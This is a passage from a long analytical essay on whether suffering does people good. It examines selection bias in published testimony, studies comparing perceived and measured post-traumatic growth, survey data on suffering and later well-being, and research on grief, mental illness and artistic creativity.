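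The pattern is less certain to hold for illness. The meta-analysis *All's well that ends (and peaks) well* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) found a large peak-end effect, stronger than the effect of duration. But Scharbert et al. (2025) describe the evidence from outside the laboratory as mixed, with some studies finding no effect of peaks or ends after accounting for the average of all moments. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the effect weakened somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event, as people relied more on general knowledge about it, and people write memoirs years later. Kahneman and colleagues also expect duration to matter when an episode lasts much longer than people expected. The cold-water result is therefore a better reason to doubt someone's memory of last Sunday's marathon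 than their memory of a long illness.

### What audiences want to hear

In *Redemptive Stories and Those Who Tell Them are Preferred in the U.S*, McLean, Delker and colleagues (2020) asked 1,872 American adults to rate stories about six types of traumatic event. Some stories ended in growth or another good resolution, and others ended badly. As the researchers had predicted, participants preferred the redemptive stories. They also preferred the people who told them, judging them more likable and crediting them with more desirable traits.

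This gives people who suffer a reason to find a good ending to their story, or to keep quiet if they can't. It also affects which accounts get published, since publishers and editors presumably know what readers like. McLean and colleagues see a risk in a culture that makes this kind of storytelling almost compulsory. *Suffering, critical illness, and radical bodily doubt* similarly urges people to resist "bright-siding" (insisting on the positive side).

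Two of the predictions in the American study failed. One was that a belief that people generally get what they deserve would explain the preference for redemptive stories. The other was that participants would think redemptive stories were more common than the other stories, and they did not. The study therefore doesn't support critics who say that redemptive stories have fooled the public into thinking trauma usually ends well. It shows what people like to hear, and people can like an ending while knowing that it is unusual.

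The preference also varies with the subject, the place and the listener. *Who has to tell their trauma story* suggests that it may not extend equally to survivors of sexual violence, so their stories may be unwelcome even when they end hopefully. *Study explores how culture shapes the stories we tell about adversity* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports research by Ariana Turner and colleagues in which stories of hardship differed significantly between cultures, so the American result may not apply elsewhere. *Sharing Our Stories* (Wasinger, Costabile and Boytos, 2022), a conference poster, reported that people use redemptive storytelling less with listeners they are close to. If that holds up, the readers of a memoir about illness may get a more redemptive account than the writer's sister does.

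### How a minority can sound like a majority

A small calculation shows how much these filters could matter. Suppose 1,000 people have the same illness and 10% of them, or 100 people, benefit from it. Half of those 100 talk about it publicly, which makes 50 accounts of benefit. Of the other 900, only 5% talk, which makes 45 accounts without any benefit. The share of accounts that report a benefit is then

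0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045) ≈ 0.53, or about 53%.

Even though every speaker was honest and the listener counted correctly, a listener who heard all 95 accounts could conclude that the illness does most people good, when it did so for one person in ten.

More generally, let *b* be the share of sufferers who benefit, *s* the chance that someone who benefited speaks, and *r* the chance that someone who didn't benefit speaks. The share of accounts that report a benefit is *bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)*r*). The result depends heavily on the numbers:

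| Sufferers who benefit | Of these, how many speak | Of the rest, how many speak | Accounts that report a benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 10% | 50% | 25% | 18% |
| 10% | 50% | 5% | 53% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% | 85% |
| 50% | 50% | 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 9% |

When everyone is equally likely to speak, the share of accounts that report a benefit matches the true rate. When people who benefited are twice as likely to speak, that share rises to 18%, which is too high but still far from a majority. The percentages depend on the ratio of *s* to *r*, not on how many people speak overall. If everyone became half as likely to speak, there would be half as many accounts, but the percentages would stay the same.

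In both of the last two rows, 9% of the accounts report a benefit, but the illness helped 1% of sufferers in one and half of them in the other. A listener therefore can't tell from the accounts alone what share of sufferers the illness helped.

So far the calculation assumes that everyone reports their own case correctly, but memory and audiences may change what people say as well as who says it. If 9 of the 45 speakers who gained nothing say they benefited, the share of accounts that report a benefit rises from 53% to 62%. Psychologists have tested the separate question of whether people who say they have grown are right.

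### When only the mild cases speak

In the first model, the listener draws the wrong conclusion about people who all have the same illness. The listener can make a different mistake when severity determines who speaks. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 sufferers had mild hardship and 200 had severe suffering. Of the mild cases, 40% (320 people) benefited, compared with 2% (four people) of the severe cases. A quarter of the mild cases speak, whether or not they benefited, and none of the severe cases do.

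The listener now hears 200 accounts, 80 of which (40%) describe a benefit. That rate is exactly right for mild hardship. It is also fairly close to the true figure for all 1,000 people, 32%, so the mistake is easy to miss. But a listener who applies the 40% to severe hardship will expect 80 of the 200 people who went through it to benefit, when only four did.

Accounts from a thousand more runners would make the figure for runners more precise but would add no information about the patient without morphine. The listener would have heard the same 200 accounts if the true rate among the severe cases had been 60%, so this model does not prove either that severe suffering is useless or that it is useful.

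Real filters rarely exclude every severe case. Suppose four of the 200 severe cases do speak. They contribute only four of the 204 accounts and barely change the overall percentage, so the listener has to count them separately to notice them. Even then, four accounts are too few to give a reliable percentage for severe cases.

A defender cannot reliably estimate how many people benefit from severe suffering by extrapolating from milder hardship. If 20% of people benefit from light hardship and 40% from moderate hardship, a straight line gives 60% for severe suffering, but a curve that rises and then falls fits the two figures just as well. Physical training follows such a curve, because a heavier load makes a runner fitter only up to the point of injury.

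### What this kind of argument can and cannot show

The filters on who speaks about suffering do not show that it does people no good. If 53% of the accounts of an illness report a benefit, the true rate is 53% if everyone is equally likely to speak. It is about 10% if people who benefited are ten times as likely to speak as people who didn't, and about 92% if the reverse is true. A critic who treats the low figure as established makes the same kind of mistake as someone who takes the accounts at face value.

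The argument keeps much of its force even if we accept this objection. Someone who wants to delay their brother's treatment because depression might make him wiser needs a reason to expect that. If their reason was the stories they had heard, and those stories aren't good evidence, they no longer have one. The case for treating him doesn't require proof that untreated depression has never made anyone wiser.

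A defender can also fairly ask for evidence that the filters favour accounts of benefit. That evidence varies in strength. Death clearly removes people who could not have gained any benefit that depended on living longer. The American ratings show directly that audiences favour stories of redemption. The evidence that people hide suffering that brought no benefit is weaker, because Vinding offers a general explanation but no figures for how much less often such people speak. The ten-to-one ratio in the worked example is therefore only an illustration. If the real ratio is about two to one, public testimony about an illness still overstates how many sufferers benefit, but it makes a minority sound like a majority only when more than about a third of them do.

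In some collections of testimony about severe suffering, redemption is hard to find. Langer (2001) argues that the life stories of many Holocaust witnesses are also "death stories", involving the partial death of the self, and that it is futile to look for a rebirth of the part that died. These witnesses passed the filters without a good ending. That weakens any claim that only happy survivors get heard, but it hardly supports using survivors' testimony to praise suffering. Historians also sought out these accounts, whereas people with ordinary long illnesses generally have to volunteer theirs.

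Some filters work in the opposite direction. A clinic sees people while they are ill and loses touch with many of them once they are well. Suppose half of new depressions last one month and half last twelve, and everyone attends the clinic until they recover. On any given day, the clinic will have twelve long-term patients for every short-term one, so long cases will make up 92% of its patients. A doctor who judged depression by these patients would think it lasted longer, and perhaps did more harm, than it usually does.

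Depressed people who say that nothing good has come of their illness may also be overlooking benefits because of their low mood. Vinding notes that people with major depression, unlike most people, remember negative things better than positive ones. Marsh, Hammond and Crawford (2019), in *Thinking about negative life events as a mediator*, asked 296 people to rate how they felt about good and bad events in their lives, both when the events happened and at the time of the study. Feelings about both kinds of event had faded less in people with more depressive symptoms. For bad events, this was partly because they thought about them more. Walker, Yancu and Skowronski (2014), in *Trait anxiety reduces affective fading for both positive and negative autobiographical memories*, found in three studies that feelings also faded less in more anxious people, though Marsh and colleagues found no such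 link.

Depressed people's gloomier accounts could also be right. Their feelings about the past have faded less, so they may be better witnesses to how bad things were, even if they are worse witnesses to what came of them. Since depression makes many people say less, their accounts may do little to balance the cheerful ones in public.

Opposite filters cancel out only if they are equally strong and affect the same listener, which is usually not the case. The doctor in the clinic probably overestimates the lasting harm of depression, while the reader of recovery memoirs probably overestimates its benefits. Comparing their impressions might improve both estimates, but averaging them would not give the true rate.

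A better method is to choose the people before anyone knows how they will fare. A researcher could enrol everyone in a town who is diagnosed with depression in a given year and later follow up with all of them, including those who stopped seeing a doctor, and with the families of those who died. The findings would then depend much less on who volunteers a story or who is still in treatment. The study would still miss people who never went to a doctor, who probably include those with the longest untreated depressions.

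## Check whether people really grow

Some psychologists have used a similar method, testing people before and after a misfortune. They were looking for post-traumatic growth, the positive psychological change that is supposed to come from struggling with a traumatic event. If they had regularly found it, praise of suffering would no longer have to rest on testimony. But most researchers still measure growth by asking people to look back on how they have changed, and the two methods often give different results.

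### Looking back and testing twice

Tedeschi and Calhoun (1996) reviewed the benefits people reported after disasters, combat and other ordeals, such as the "emotional growth" that some parents of ill children described. They also created the Posttraumatic Growth Inventory, which is still the most widely used measure. Its 21 items cover relationships, new possibilities, personal strength, spirituality and appreciation of life. People rate how far statements such as "I have more compassion for others" have become true of them because of their crisis, from 0 (no change) to 5 (a very large change). *Do we really know if adversity makes us stronger?* (Jayawickreme, 2022) gives 58% to 83% as the share of survivors who report positive change in at least some part of their lives.

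Such an item is hard to answer accurately. As Jayawickreme points out, a person has to judge how compassionate they are now, remember how compassionate they were before, compare the two, estimate the size of the difference, and decide how much of it the event caused. People are not good at this even without a trauma. In one study Jayawickreme describes, researchers measured the personalities of 290 students six times over four years of college, then asked them how much they had changed. The correlation between perceived and measured change was only about 0.2, where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect match.

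The inventory also has no way to record a loss. Someone who has become less compassionate can only answer 0, the same as someone who hasn't changed.

The alternative is to ask people about their present state before and after the event, then subtract the first score from the second. The difference is called measured growth, while perceived growth is what people report when looking back. The table below uses invented data to show how the two can differ. Four people took a test of closeness to others, scored from 0 to 100, before and after an accident. After the accident, they also rated from 0 to 50 how much closer to others it had made them.

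| Person | Closeness before | Closeness after | Measured change | Perceived growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 60 | 66 | +6 | 40 |
| Ben | 50 | 56 | +6 | 10 |
| Carla | 62 | 52 | −10 | 40 |
| Dev | 56 | 46 | −10 | 10 |
| Average | 57 | 55 | −2 | 25 |

All four perceive some growth, but their average closeness fell. Perceived growth also does not show who grew. Ana and Carla gave the same rating, although Ana's score rose by 6 and Carla's fell by 10. The correlation between the last two columns is exactly zero.

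Carla may sincerely believe she has grown. She could be misremembering her old score as 40 instead of 62, or comparing herself with the worst week after the accident, when she wouldn't see anyone. Improving from that week is recovery, and it counts as growth only if she ends up above where she was before the accident.

### Studies that used both measures

The best-known comparison of the two measures is by Frazier, Tennen and colleagues (2009), in *Does self-reported posttraumatic growth reflect genuine positive change?* They tested students twice, two months apart, and 122 reported a traumatic event in between. Perceived growth was mostly unrelated to measured change. Students who perceived more growth had become more distressed since the first test, whereas measured growth was associated with lower distress.

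Boals, Bedford and Callahan (2019), in *Perceptions of Change after a Trauma and Perceived Posttraumatic Growth*, repeated the study at another American university. They tested 282 students at the start of a semester and 221 of them again at the end. Between the two tests, 64 had experienced a trauma, such as a road accident, a natural disaster or an unwanted sexual experience. Frazier's group had found a weak positive correlation of 0.22 between perceived growth and the main measure of actual growth. Boals's group found a correlation of −0.22, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero in a group this small.

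Boals and colleagues also asked the students at the end of the semester to rate how they had been doing at the start, in a question that did not mention trauma. The ratings suggest that the students with a trauma thought they had declined by about 3 points on average, but their measured scores had fallen by nearly 5. Yet they averaged 38 out of 105 on the growth inventory. These results are compatible because a questionnaire that records only gains can give a positive total to a group that has declined.

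The students' neutral comparisons followed their measured change fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. Some of that agreement arises because both calculations use the same end-of-semester score. Still, the students seem to have had some idea of how they had changed, and to have judged it less accurately when asked how much their trauma had improved them.

A semester is short, and Boals and colleagues accept that real growth can take months or years. They add that some of these events may not have shaken people's core beliefs, which is necessary for growth according to the theory behind the inventory. So neither study can rule out slow growth after a very grave event. But the students reported growth within weeks, so high scores on the inventory are weak evidence that growth has happened.

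The events were much graver in *Retrospective and prospective measures of post-traumatic growth reflect different processes* (Corman, Rubio and colleagues, 2021), which followed patients at three French hospitals who had stem-cell transplants, mostly for blood cancers. The patients took tests on the inventory's five areas in the week after the transplant and again at five months, when they also completed the inventory itself. Average scores fell clearly in four of the five areas. When Corman and colleagues looked at each patient individually, counting only changes larger than measurement error could explain, overall scores rose for 5.6% of patients and fell for 40.8%.

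The same patients reported moderate growth on the inventory, averaging 2.67 on the scale from 0 to 5. Perceived growth correlated weakly with measured growth, at 0.25. The patients who later perceived the most growth tended to have been the happiest before they went into hospital.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The first test of growth came after the transplant and long after the diagnosis, so it does not show what the patients were like before they had cancer, and they may have grown earlier in the illness. The paired tests also don't always measure the same thing. Patients gave their highest growth ratings to appreciation of life, but the matching test measured satisfaction with life, which had fallen. Someone could appreciate life more and still be less satisfied with it because they are too weak to work.

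Corman and colleagues raise the more general problem that people's standards can change between tests. A patient who thought herself very compassionate before the transplant may spend weeks among devoted nurses, raise her standard for compassion, and give herself a lower score even though she now treats people better. Before-and-after tests would not detect her growth. This is a good reason to ask friends and relatives as well, or to look at what people do. It is a less convincing explanation of the falls in life satisfaction.

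Science News' *The idea that many people grow following trauma may be a myth* reports that some researchers at a 2022 conference called findings of post-traumatic growth "largely illusory". That seems fair for findings that rest on the inventory alone, but flaws in the inventory don't show that growth itself is an illusion.

### Whether growth requires suffering

The largest review of repeated tests is *Does Growth Require Suffering?* (Mangelsdorf, Eid and Luhmann, 2018). It combines 122 studies of major life events, with 98,436 participants, and leaves out any measure that asked people to judge their own growth in hindsight. It includes good events as well as bad ones because earlier researchers had found that people also report growth after happy events, such as becoming a grandparent.

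In studies that began before the events took place, Mangelsdorf and colleagues found that self-esteem, relationships and the sense of mastery over one's life tended to improve after both good and bad events. They found no general evidence that bad events had the stronger effect. They also found no growth in meaning or spirituality, which counts against the view that suffering is valuable mainly because it gives life meaning.

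Most of the studies that had a comparison group found no significant difference between people who went through the event and people who didn't. The comparison matters because people change anyway. Young adults in particular tend to mature, so a student whose father dies may be more capable two years later partly because two years have passed. Without a comparison group, researchers would attribute all of that change to the bereavement.

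These results are strong evidence against the claim that people *must* suffer to grow, but weaker evidence against the claim that suffering *can* help, because a comparison that finds no significant difference may have included too few people to detect one. Mangelsdorf and colleagues say the field needs more controlled studies to settle whether real growth follows major events.

### What 200,000 people reported a year later

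The Global Flourishing Study, a survey of adults in 23 countries and territories, measures suffering itself instead of particular events. *Longitudinal associations of suffering with subsequent multidimensional well-being* (Cowden, Padgett and colleagues, 2026) uses the survey's first two rounds, with 207,919 participants. In the first round, people rated how much they were suffering, physically or mentally, as "not at all", "not very much", "some" or "a lot". About 43% answered "some" or "a lot". Cowden and colleagues compared this group with everyone else on 56 outcomes roughly a year later. They had registered the outcomes and the analysis before they had access to the data, so they could not pick out the most striking results afterwards.

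The people who had been suffering were worse off on most outcomes. They scored 0.22 standard deviations lower on a broad index of well-being, a medium-sized difference by the guidelines Cowden and colleagues use. They were less happy, lonelier, in worse health and less financially secure. They scored lower on the index in all 23 places, but the number of outcomes on which they did worse varied. It was 49 of 55 in the United States and only eight in Nigeria.

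These figures come from a basic analysis that adjusts for characteristics such as age, education, religion and childhood circumstances, but not for how well people were doing in the first round. Someone who was already lonely and poor might be suffering for that reason and still be lonely and poor a year later, even if the suffering itself had no effect. A stricter analysis also adjusts for a statistical summary of first-round well-being, and the difference on the index shrinks from 0.22 to 0.03.

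The stricter analysis may adjust for too much. If suffering had already made someone lonely by the first round, adjusting for loneliness removes part of the harm that suffering did. Cowden and colleagues tentatively suggest that the true effect lies between the two estimates. If so, suffering probably does some lasting harm to well-being, but quoting only the larger estimate overstates it.

The nine outcomes on character and helping are the most relevant to the claim that suffering builds character. The first five rows of the table show differences measured in standard deviations, where 0 means no difference. The last four show ratios, where 1.00 means that people who had been suffering were as likely as others to show the behaviour or trait.

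| Outcome a year later | Basic analysis | Stricter analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Hope | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Gratitude | −0.10 | −0.02 |
| Wanting to promote good | −0.07 | 0.00 |
| Delaying gratification | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Showing love or care | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Forgiving others | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Giving to charity | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Volunteering | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Helping a stranger | 1.01 | 1.00 |

The basic analysis compares people who had been suffering with similar people who had not, rather than with their own earlier selves. The sufferers may have been less hopeful to begin with, so their lower scores for hope and gratitude do not prove that suffering reduced these traits. But if suffering usually built character, we would expect clearly positive results somewhere in the table. The only clearly positive result is for helping strangers, and it disappears in the stricter analysis.

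In *Can Hardship Deepen Our Compassion?*, Cowden connects the result on strangers to "altruism born of suffering", the idea that suffering can deepen people's concern for others and move them to help. Cowden calls the association quite small and does not claim that suffering is good or necessary. If 100 of every 200 people who were not suffering helped a stranger in the past month, a ratio of 1.01 means that 101 of every 200 people who had been suffering did so.

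Even that one extra person may be due to chance. If suffering had no effect on any of the 56 outcomes, about three would still pass the usual 5% significance test. The result on helping strangers passes that test but not the much stricter one that Cowden and colleagues set to allow for the number of outcomes. The question also covers only whether people helped a stranger in the past month, so it would miss an increase from helping once a month to helping every day.

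A defender of altruism born of suffering could reply that people in pain may care more than their behaviour suggests, because they have less money and energy to give. That would explain flat results for charity and volunteering better than it would explain lower scores for wanting to promote good.

A more serious limit of the survey as a test of character-building is that it covers only a year. Many of the people who were suffering in the first round were presumably still suffering in the second, so they had not yet had the period of recovery in which growth happens in most redemptive stories. Someone with a bad back and someone whose child has died also count the same if both answer "a lot" to the question about suffering. The survey is therefore evidence about suffering in ordinary populations, but it provides little evidence about extreme suffering in particular.

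### Some adversity, but not a lot

The best evidence for a benefit concerns moderate adversity. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Us*, Seery, Holman and Silver (2010) followed a national sample for several years and compared people by their lifetime adversity. People with some past adversity reported better mental health and well-being than people with either a great deal or none. According to the abstract, they had fewer symptoms of post-traumatic stress and were more satisfied with their lives, and recent misfortunes affected them least.

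This is a point in favour of hardship. It doesn't depend on people judging their own growth, and the sample wasn't limited to those with a success to report. A plausible explanation is that people who have coped with a few bad events learn that they can cope.

The result still comes from comparing different people. Those who report no past adversity may differ in other ways, such as being younger or having led more isolated lives, and some may have forgotten or left out bad events. The benefit was also in resilience and well-being, which are worth having but are not the same as kindness or wisdom.

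The main difficulty in applying the result to severe suffering is that people with a lot of adversity did worse than people with a moderate amount, the opposite of what a defender needs. We can also infer little from a measure of lifetime adversity about how bad any one event should be.

### Why people see growth that tests don't find

Jayawickreme groups the explanations for doubtful reports of growth into a few kinds, one of which concerns self-esteem. A trauma can make people feel like victims, and they can restore some pride by deciding that they have become stronger. If they can't easily raise their opinion of themselves now, they can lower their opinion of their past selves. In experiments that Jayawickreme cites, Cathy McFarland and Celeste Alvaro found that people belittled their past selves in just the areas where they claimed to have grown.

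Boals and colleagues tested students who had experienced a trauma and found that they did very little to run down their past selves. When the students recalled how they had been at the start of the semester, their average rating was only about one point below the one they had given at the time. It may be easier to run down one's past self after more than a few months.

Another explanation is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Its best-known application to hardship is effort justification, the tendency to value something more because it was hard to get. A person who has been through a terrible year may struggle to accept that it was simply terrible, and conclude that they must have learned something from it. Jayawickreme describes a different clash. Most people expect a trauma to devastate them, and when they find they are managing fairly well, they may explain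 the surprise by deciding they have grown.

People can also cope by searching for benefits, and in a culture where redemptive stories are popular, they learn from those stories which benefits to look for. None of these explanations implies that people are lying or that every report is false. Someone with a motive to believe that they have become more patient may really have become more patient.

Perceived growth might do people good even if it is partly a way of coping. *Perceived posttraumatic growth after interpersonal trauma and subsequent well-being* (Chen, Ortega Bechara and colleagues, 2022) found some evidence for this among 636 Colombian university students who had been hurt by another person. Students who perceived more growth in late 2021 did better in February 2022 on 15 of 17 outcomes, including life satisfaction, sleep and forgivingness. The researchers adjusted for students'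 earlier scores on the same outcomes, so the result does not simply reflect who was already doing well.

In the two American studies, perceived growth was associated with rising distress. Boals and colleagues suggest how believing that one has grown could still help. The most distressed people may have the greatest need for this belief, and it may relieve some, but not all, of their distress. Researchers would then find the belief and distress together, just as they would find painkillers in the homes of people in pain.

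Believing they have grown may therefore have some value for people who have already suffered, and a friend has little reason to argue them out of it. But Chen and colleagues compared hurt students only with other hurt students, so their results do not show that any student ended up better off than if nobody had hurt them.

### The growth that averages can hide

An average can stay flat while many people improve. If 70 people out of 100 gain 5 points after an illness and the other 30 lose 12 points, the average falls slightly, even though most people grew. Cowden and colleagues accept that suffering might improve some people's character without improving most people's. Jayawickreme thinks psychologists should look more closely at the people who really change.

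This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from flat averages that nobody grows. It works less well against the transplant study, which counted patients individually and found about seven who declined for every one who grew. Only four or five people (5.6%) grew, and with the usual statistical cut-off, one or two of the patients studied would seem to grow by chance alone.

Researchers can also look for groups of people who follow different paths. *Understanding Posttraumatic Growth Following Lifetime Trauma* (Gendre, Soubelet and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 244 French adults up to three times over a year and sorted them into three classes. The "constructive" class, a quarter of the sample, had high perceived growth, falling post-traumatic stress symptoms and more positive thinking. The "struggling" class, at 45.5%, had moderate perceived growth and more depressive symptoms. The remaining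 29.5% perceived little or no growth.

A defender might say that the constructive class did grow and that averages hide it. People in this class had more support from others and were more likely to seek it, which fits the idea that growth depends on conditions as well as on suffering. But Gendre and colleagues used the backward-looking inventory, on average nine years after the trauma, and had no test from before it to show that anyone had changed. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress fell in all three classes, including among people who perceived no growth.

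People in the constructive class also scored highest on a test of positive illusions, such as unrealistic optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. Some of their growth may be real and some imagined, and we can't tell them apart from this study. The division into classes is also a little uncertain, because one of the three standard measures of fit was slightly better for a single group.

So these studies support the claim that suffering *can* make people grow, but they give much less support to the claim that it *usually does*. A one-in-twenty chance of growth is a poor reason to withhold help from a patient, especially when a much larger share of patients decline and nobody has shown that help would prevent the growth.

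### People who drop out

Dropout can bring survivorship bias back into before-and-after studies. Suppose 100 patients enrol, 50 complete the last test, and 10 of those 50 have grown. The study will report that 20% of patients grew. The true figure is 10% if none of the patients who left grew, and 40% if 30 of them did.

The direction of the error depends on who leaves. In the French study of classes, people who answered only the first survey had more psychological symptoms and less social support than those who stayed, and more of them had suffered their trauma in childhood. The three percentages therefore probably describe a group that was doing better than the one that enrolled. But at the American university, the students who came back for the second test had been slightly more distressed at the start than those who didn't.

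In the Global Flourishing Study, 38% of participants did not answer the second survey, with losses ranging from 9% in China to 80% in Hong Kong. Cowden and colleagues estimated the missing answers from people's answers to the first survey. They also repeated the analysis using only those who stayed, giving more weight to those who resembled the people who left, and got almost the same results. Both methods can correct only for differences the researchers measured. If someone stopped answering because they had become much worse after the first survey, their earlier answers may give no sign of it.

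The losses were heaviest where the suffering was most severe. Of the 187 transplant patients who filled in the first questionnaire, 91 filled in the last. Thirty had died, and many others had left for reasons such as fatigue. The 5.6% who grew are therefore a share of the patients who were alive and well enough to answer. Those four or five people make up between 2% and 3% of all 187, and the true figure could be higher only if some of the patients who left or died had also grown.

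## Check whether suffering makes better art

Art looks like a better case for the defender than character does, because a symphony outlasts its composer and listeners can judge it without relying on the composer's own report of personal growth. "Suffering makes better art" covers three different claims. A songwriter's divorce may give them something to write about, drive them to write more, or make their songs better than the ones they would have written otherwise.

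The first claim is plainly true of some art. For *Self-perceived relations between artistic creativity and mental illness*, Boumans, Oderwald and Kroon (2024) interviewed 24 artists who had experienced mental illness, and some of them had made it a theme of their work. But a songwriter who writes about a divorce would have written about something else if the marriage had been happy, and the songs aren't better just because the divorce was real. One artist supported the second claim, telling the interviewers, "When you are whole, you do not have to create anything anymore." But participants also described crises that stopped their work altogether.

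### The works that illness prevented

People often defend all three claims by naming tormented geniuses such as Vincent van Gogh, Virginia Woolf and Robert Schumann. *The role of bipolar disorder and family wealth in choosing creative occupations* (Biasi, Dahl and Moser, 2024) mentions these artists as people who seem to have had bipolar disorder. But such a list contains only people who managed to produce great work. Illness could have prevented any number of other works without removing a name from it. Van Gogh died at 37, so nobody can see what he would have painted at 50, and a painter who became too ill at 20 to work isn't on the list.

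MacCabe, Sariaslan and colleagues (2018), in *Artistic creativity and risk for schizophrenia, bipolar disorder and unipolar depression*, explain how this happens with psychosis. It most often begins in a person's twenties, so most people who develop it have no chance to establish a career first. Those who do establish one tend to have had a later, milder or briefer illness. Borowiecki (2017) points out in *How Are You, My Dearest Mozart?* that biographers can have an incentive to dwell on the dramatic parts of a life, so the biographies behind the lists may also exaggerate.

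Even if a list of artists shows that creative people have more mood disorders than others, it doesn't show that people with mood disorders are more creative, which the claim about suffering requires. *An Updated Evaluation of the Dichotomous Link Between Creativity and Mental Health* describes a meta-analysis by Taylor that examined both relationships. Creative people had higher rates of mood disorder, but people with mood disorders were no more creative than healthy people.

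An invented example shows how both findings can hold. Suppose that in a population of a million, 100,000 people have a mood disorder and 1,000 people are writers. If 200 of the writers have the disorder, their rate is 20%, twice the rate in the population. People with the disorder are then more likely to be writers, at 0.2% compared with about 0.09% for everyone else. But 99,800 of the 100,000 people with the disorder are not writers, and their average score on a creativity test could easily be the same as anyone else's.

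### What artists make after a death

The best evidence that suffering drives artists to work comes from Borowiecki, who used software to count negative words, such as "hurt" and "grief", in 1,432 letters by Mozart, Beethoven and Liszt. For each year, he compared the share of these words with the number of important works each man composed, as listed by two music experts. A correlation alone would be hard to interpret, because a badly received piece could cause the sadness. Borowiecki therefore used mood changes linked to 12 unexpected deaths in the composers' families, which composing could not have caused.

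The calculation has two steps. In the year after a death, the composers' letters contained about 0.87 percentage points more negative words, which nearly doubled the usual share. The estimates also imply that the composers produced about 2.2 more important works in such a year than they otherwise would have. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

2.2 / 0.87 ≈ 2.5 extra works for each percentage point of negative words.

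A rise of about 37% in negative emotion led to one additional important work. Borowiecki also tested anxiety, anger and sadness separately. Sadness had the clearest effect, although even that result (p = 0.052) just misses the usual cut-off for statistical significance.

The division makes sense only if the deaths affected composing solely through mood. Borowiecki checked whether money could explain the result. The composers did not write more about money after a death, and the result held when he left out the deaths of fathers, who were usually the main earners. But a death can also change a person's duties or where they live. When Borowiecki estimated the link between negative emotion and output without using the deaths, it was close to zero after he adjusted for the composers' circumstances. He suggests that success may have cheered the composers up and hidden the effect.

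The number of letters also makes the sample look larger than it is. The study covers three men, and half of the 12 deaths were in Mozart's family. Three of those deaths occurred between November 1786 and June 1788, around the time he wrote *Don Giovanni* and his last three symphonies. Grief may have helped him write them, but he was also in his early thirties and at his creative peak. Borowiecki adjusts for age, but three composers are too few to show reliably what a composer of that age would have written without the deaths.

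*Death, Bereavement, and Creativity*, by Kathryn Graddy and Carl Lieberman, has a larger sample and suggests the opposite. They collected the death dates of relatives and close friends of 33 French and 15 American artists, along with more than 12,000 prices for the artists' paintings. They found no evidence that bereavement made the artists more creative. According to *Tortured artists torture their wallet* (2017), an announcement from the journal's publisher, INFORMS, paintings from the year after a death sold for about 35% less than the artist's other work. Major museums were also less likely to own them.

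Price is an imperfect measure of quality, since buyers may simply prefer cheerful pictures. Museums have less reason to avoid gloomy ones, so that explanation works less well for them. Pacific Standard's *Contrary to Cliché, Misery May Inhibit Creativity* reports another caveat from Graddy and Lieberman, who say that losing a parent in childhood may affect an artist differently from a death in adulthood. They note that people regarded as geniuses were more likely to have lost a parent early. That finding starts from people who became eminent, so it leaves out bereaved children who might have become artists but didn't.

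The two studies of grief may both be right, because one counts works and the other measures what each work is worth. Suppose a composer normally writes 20 pieces a year, four of them important. After a death he writes 30, five of them important. That is one more important piece, but the share has fallen from 20% to about 17%. Nobody has shown that this happened, and the studies also cover different arts and different people. Neither study supports the claim that grief makes the typical work better.

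### Bad moods in the laboratory

Psychologists can put people in a good or bad mood and then give them a creative task. *A meta-analysis of 25 years of mood-creativity research* (2008) combined 102 results on specific moods and creativity. People in positive moods were slightly more creative than people in neutral ones, with a correlation of 0.15. Negative moods made no significant difference, with a correlation of −0.03.

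That average hides differences between bad moods. *Hedonic tone and activation level in the mood-creativity link* argues that a mood's effect on creativity depends on how activating it is. Anger and fear, like happiness, lead people to produce more ideas and more original ones than sadness or depression do. If so, a songwriter who is angry after a divorce may write more, while one so depressed that they can hardly get out of bed probably won't.

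These results conflict with Borowiecki's finding about sadness, perhaps partly because of the kind of task used. In most experiments, participants list as many ideas as they can, such as new uses for a household object. *The Effect of Sadness on Visual Artistic Creativity in Non-Artists* argues that such tasks mainly measure quantity, and that negative moods may help more when judges rate a finished picture or collage. In one experiment it describes, strong social rejection improved the artwork of people with no artistic experience if they had a biological vulnerability linked to depression.

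This is evidence for the claim about quality. But the hardship in such an experiment is bounded, because the participants were well enough to take part and a researcher could stop the session. The result is weak evidence about someone who has been depressed for two years.

### Patients and their healthy relatives

The most useful evidence on mental illness comes from national registers, which include people who never became famous. In *Mental illness, suicide and creativity* (2012), Kyaga, Landén and colleagues used Swedish records on 1.17 million patients, including people who had died by suicide. They compared each patient, and each relative without the patient's disorder, with ten people of the same sex and birth year. They counted art and university teaching as creative professions.

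The table gives odds ratios, so 2.00 means a group was roughly twice as likely as its comparison group to hold that kind of job.

| Diagnosis or cause of death | Patients in any creative profession | Patients in artistic jobs | Patients who were authors | Healthy siblings in any creative profession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.75 | 0.95 | 2.09 | 1.26 |
| Bipolar disorder | 1.08 | 1.21 | 2.21 | 1.20 |
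| Depression | 0.92 | 1.07 | 1.54 | 0.98 |
| Anxiety disorders | 0.90 | 1.12 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Suicide | 0.74 | 0.93 | 1.49 | 0.98 |

Bipolar disorder was the only one of these conditions that made people more likely to work in a creative profession overall, and the increase was small. The figures for authors are much higher and favour the defender. But Kyaga and colleagues warn that people with a severe mental disorder often struggle to find and keep a job, and may turn to self-employment in the arts. In that case the illness would explain why they became authors without improving their writing. A person's job title also doesn't measure the quality of their work.

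Missing people are a problem here too, because Kyaga and colleagues had to leave out anyone with no recorded occupation. This excluded 47% of the patients with schizophrenia but only 12% of the comparison group. If none of the excluded people in either group had a creative profession, the figure of 0.75 would fall to about 0.45. Some of the excluded patients might have had creative careers if they had stayed well. Among siblings of patients with schizophrenia, 3.6% had a creative profession if the patient's occupation was missing, compared with 3.0% if it was recorded. For depression and bipolar disorder, the sibling rate was higher if the patient's occupation was recorded.

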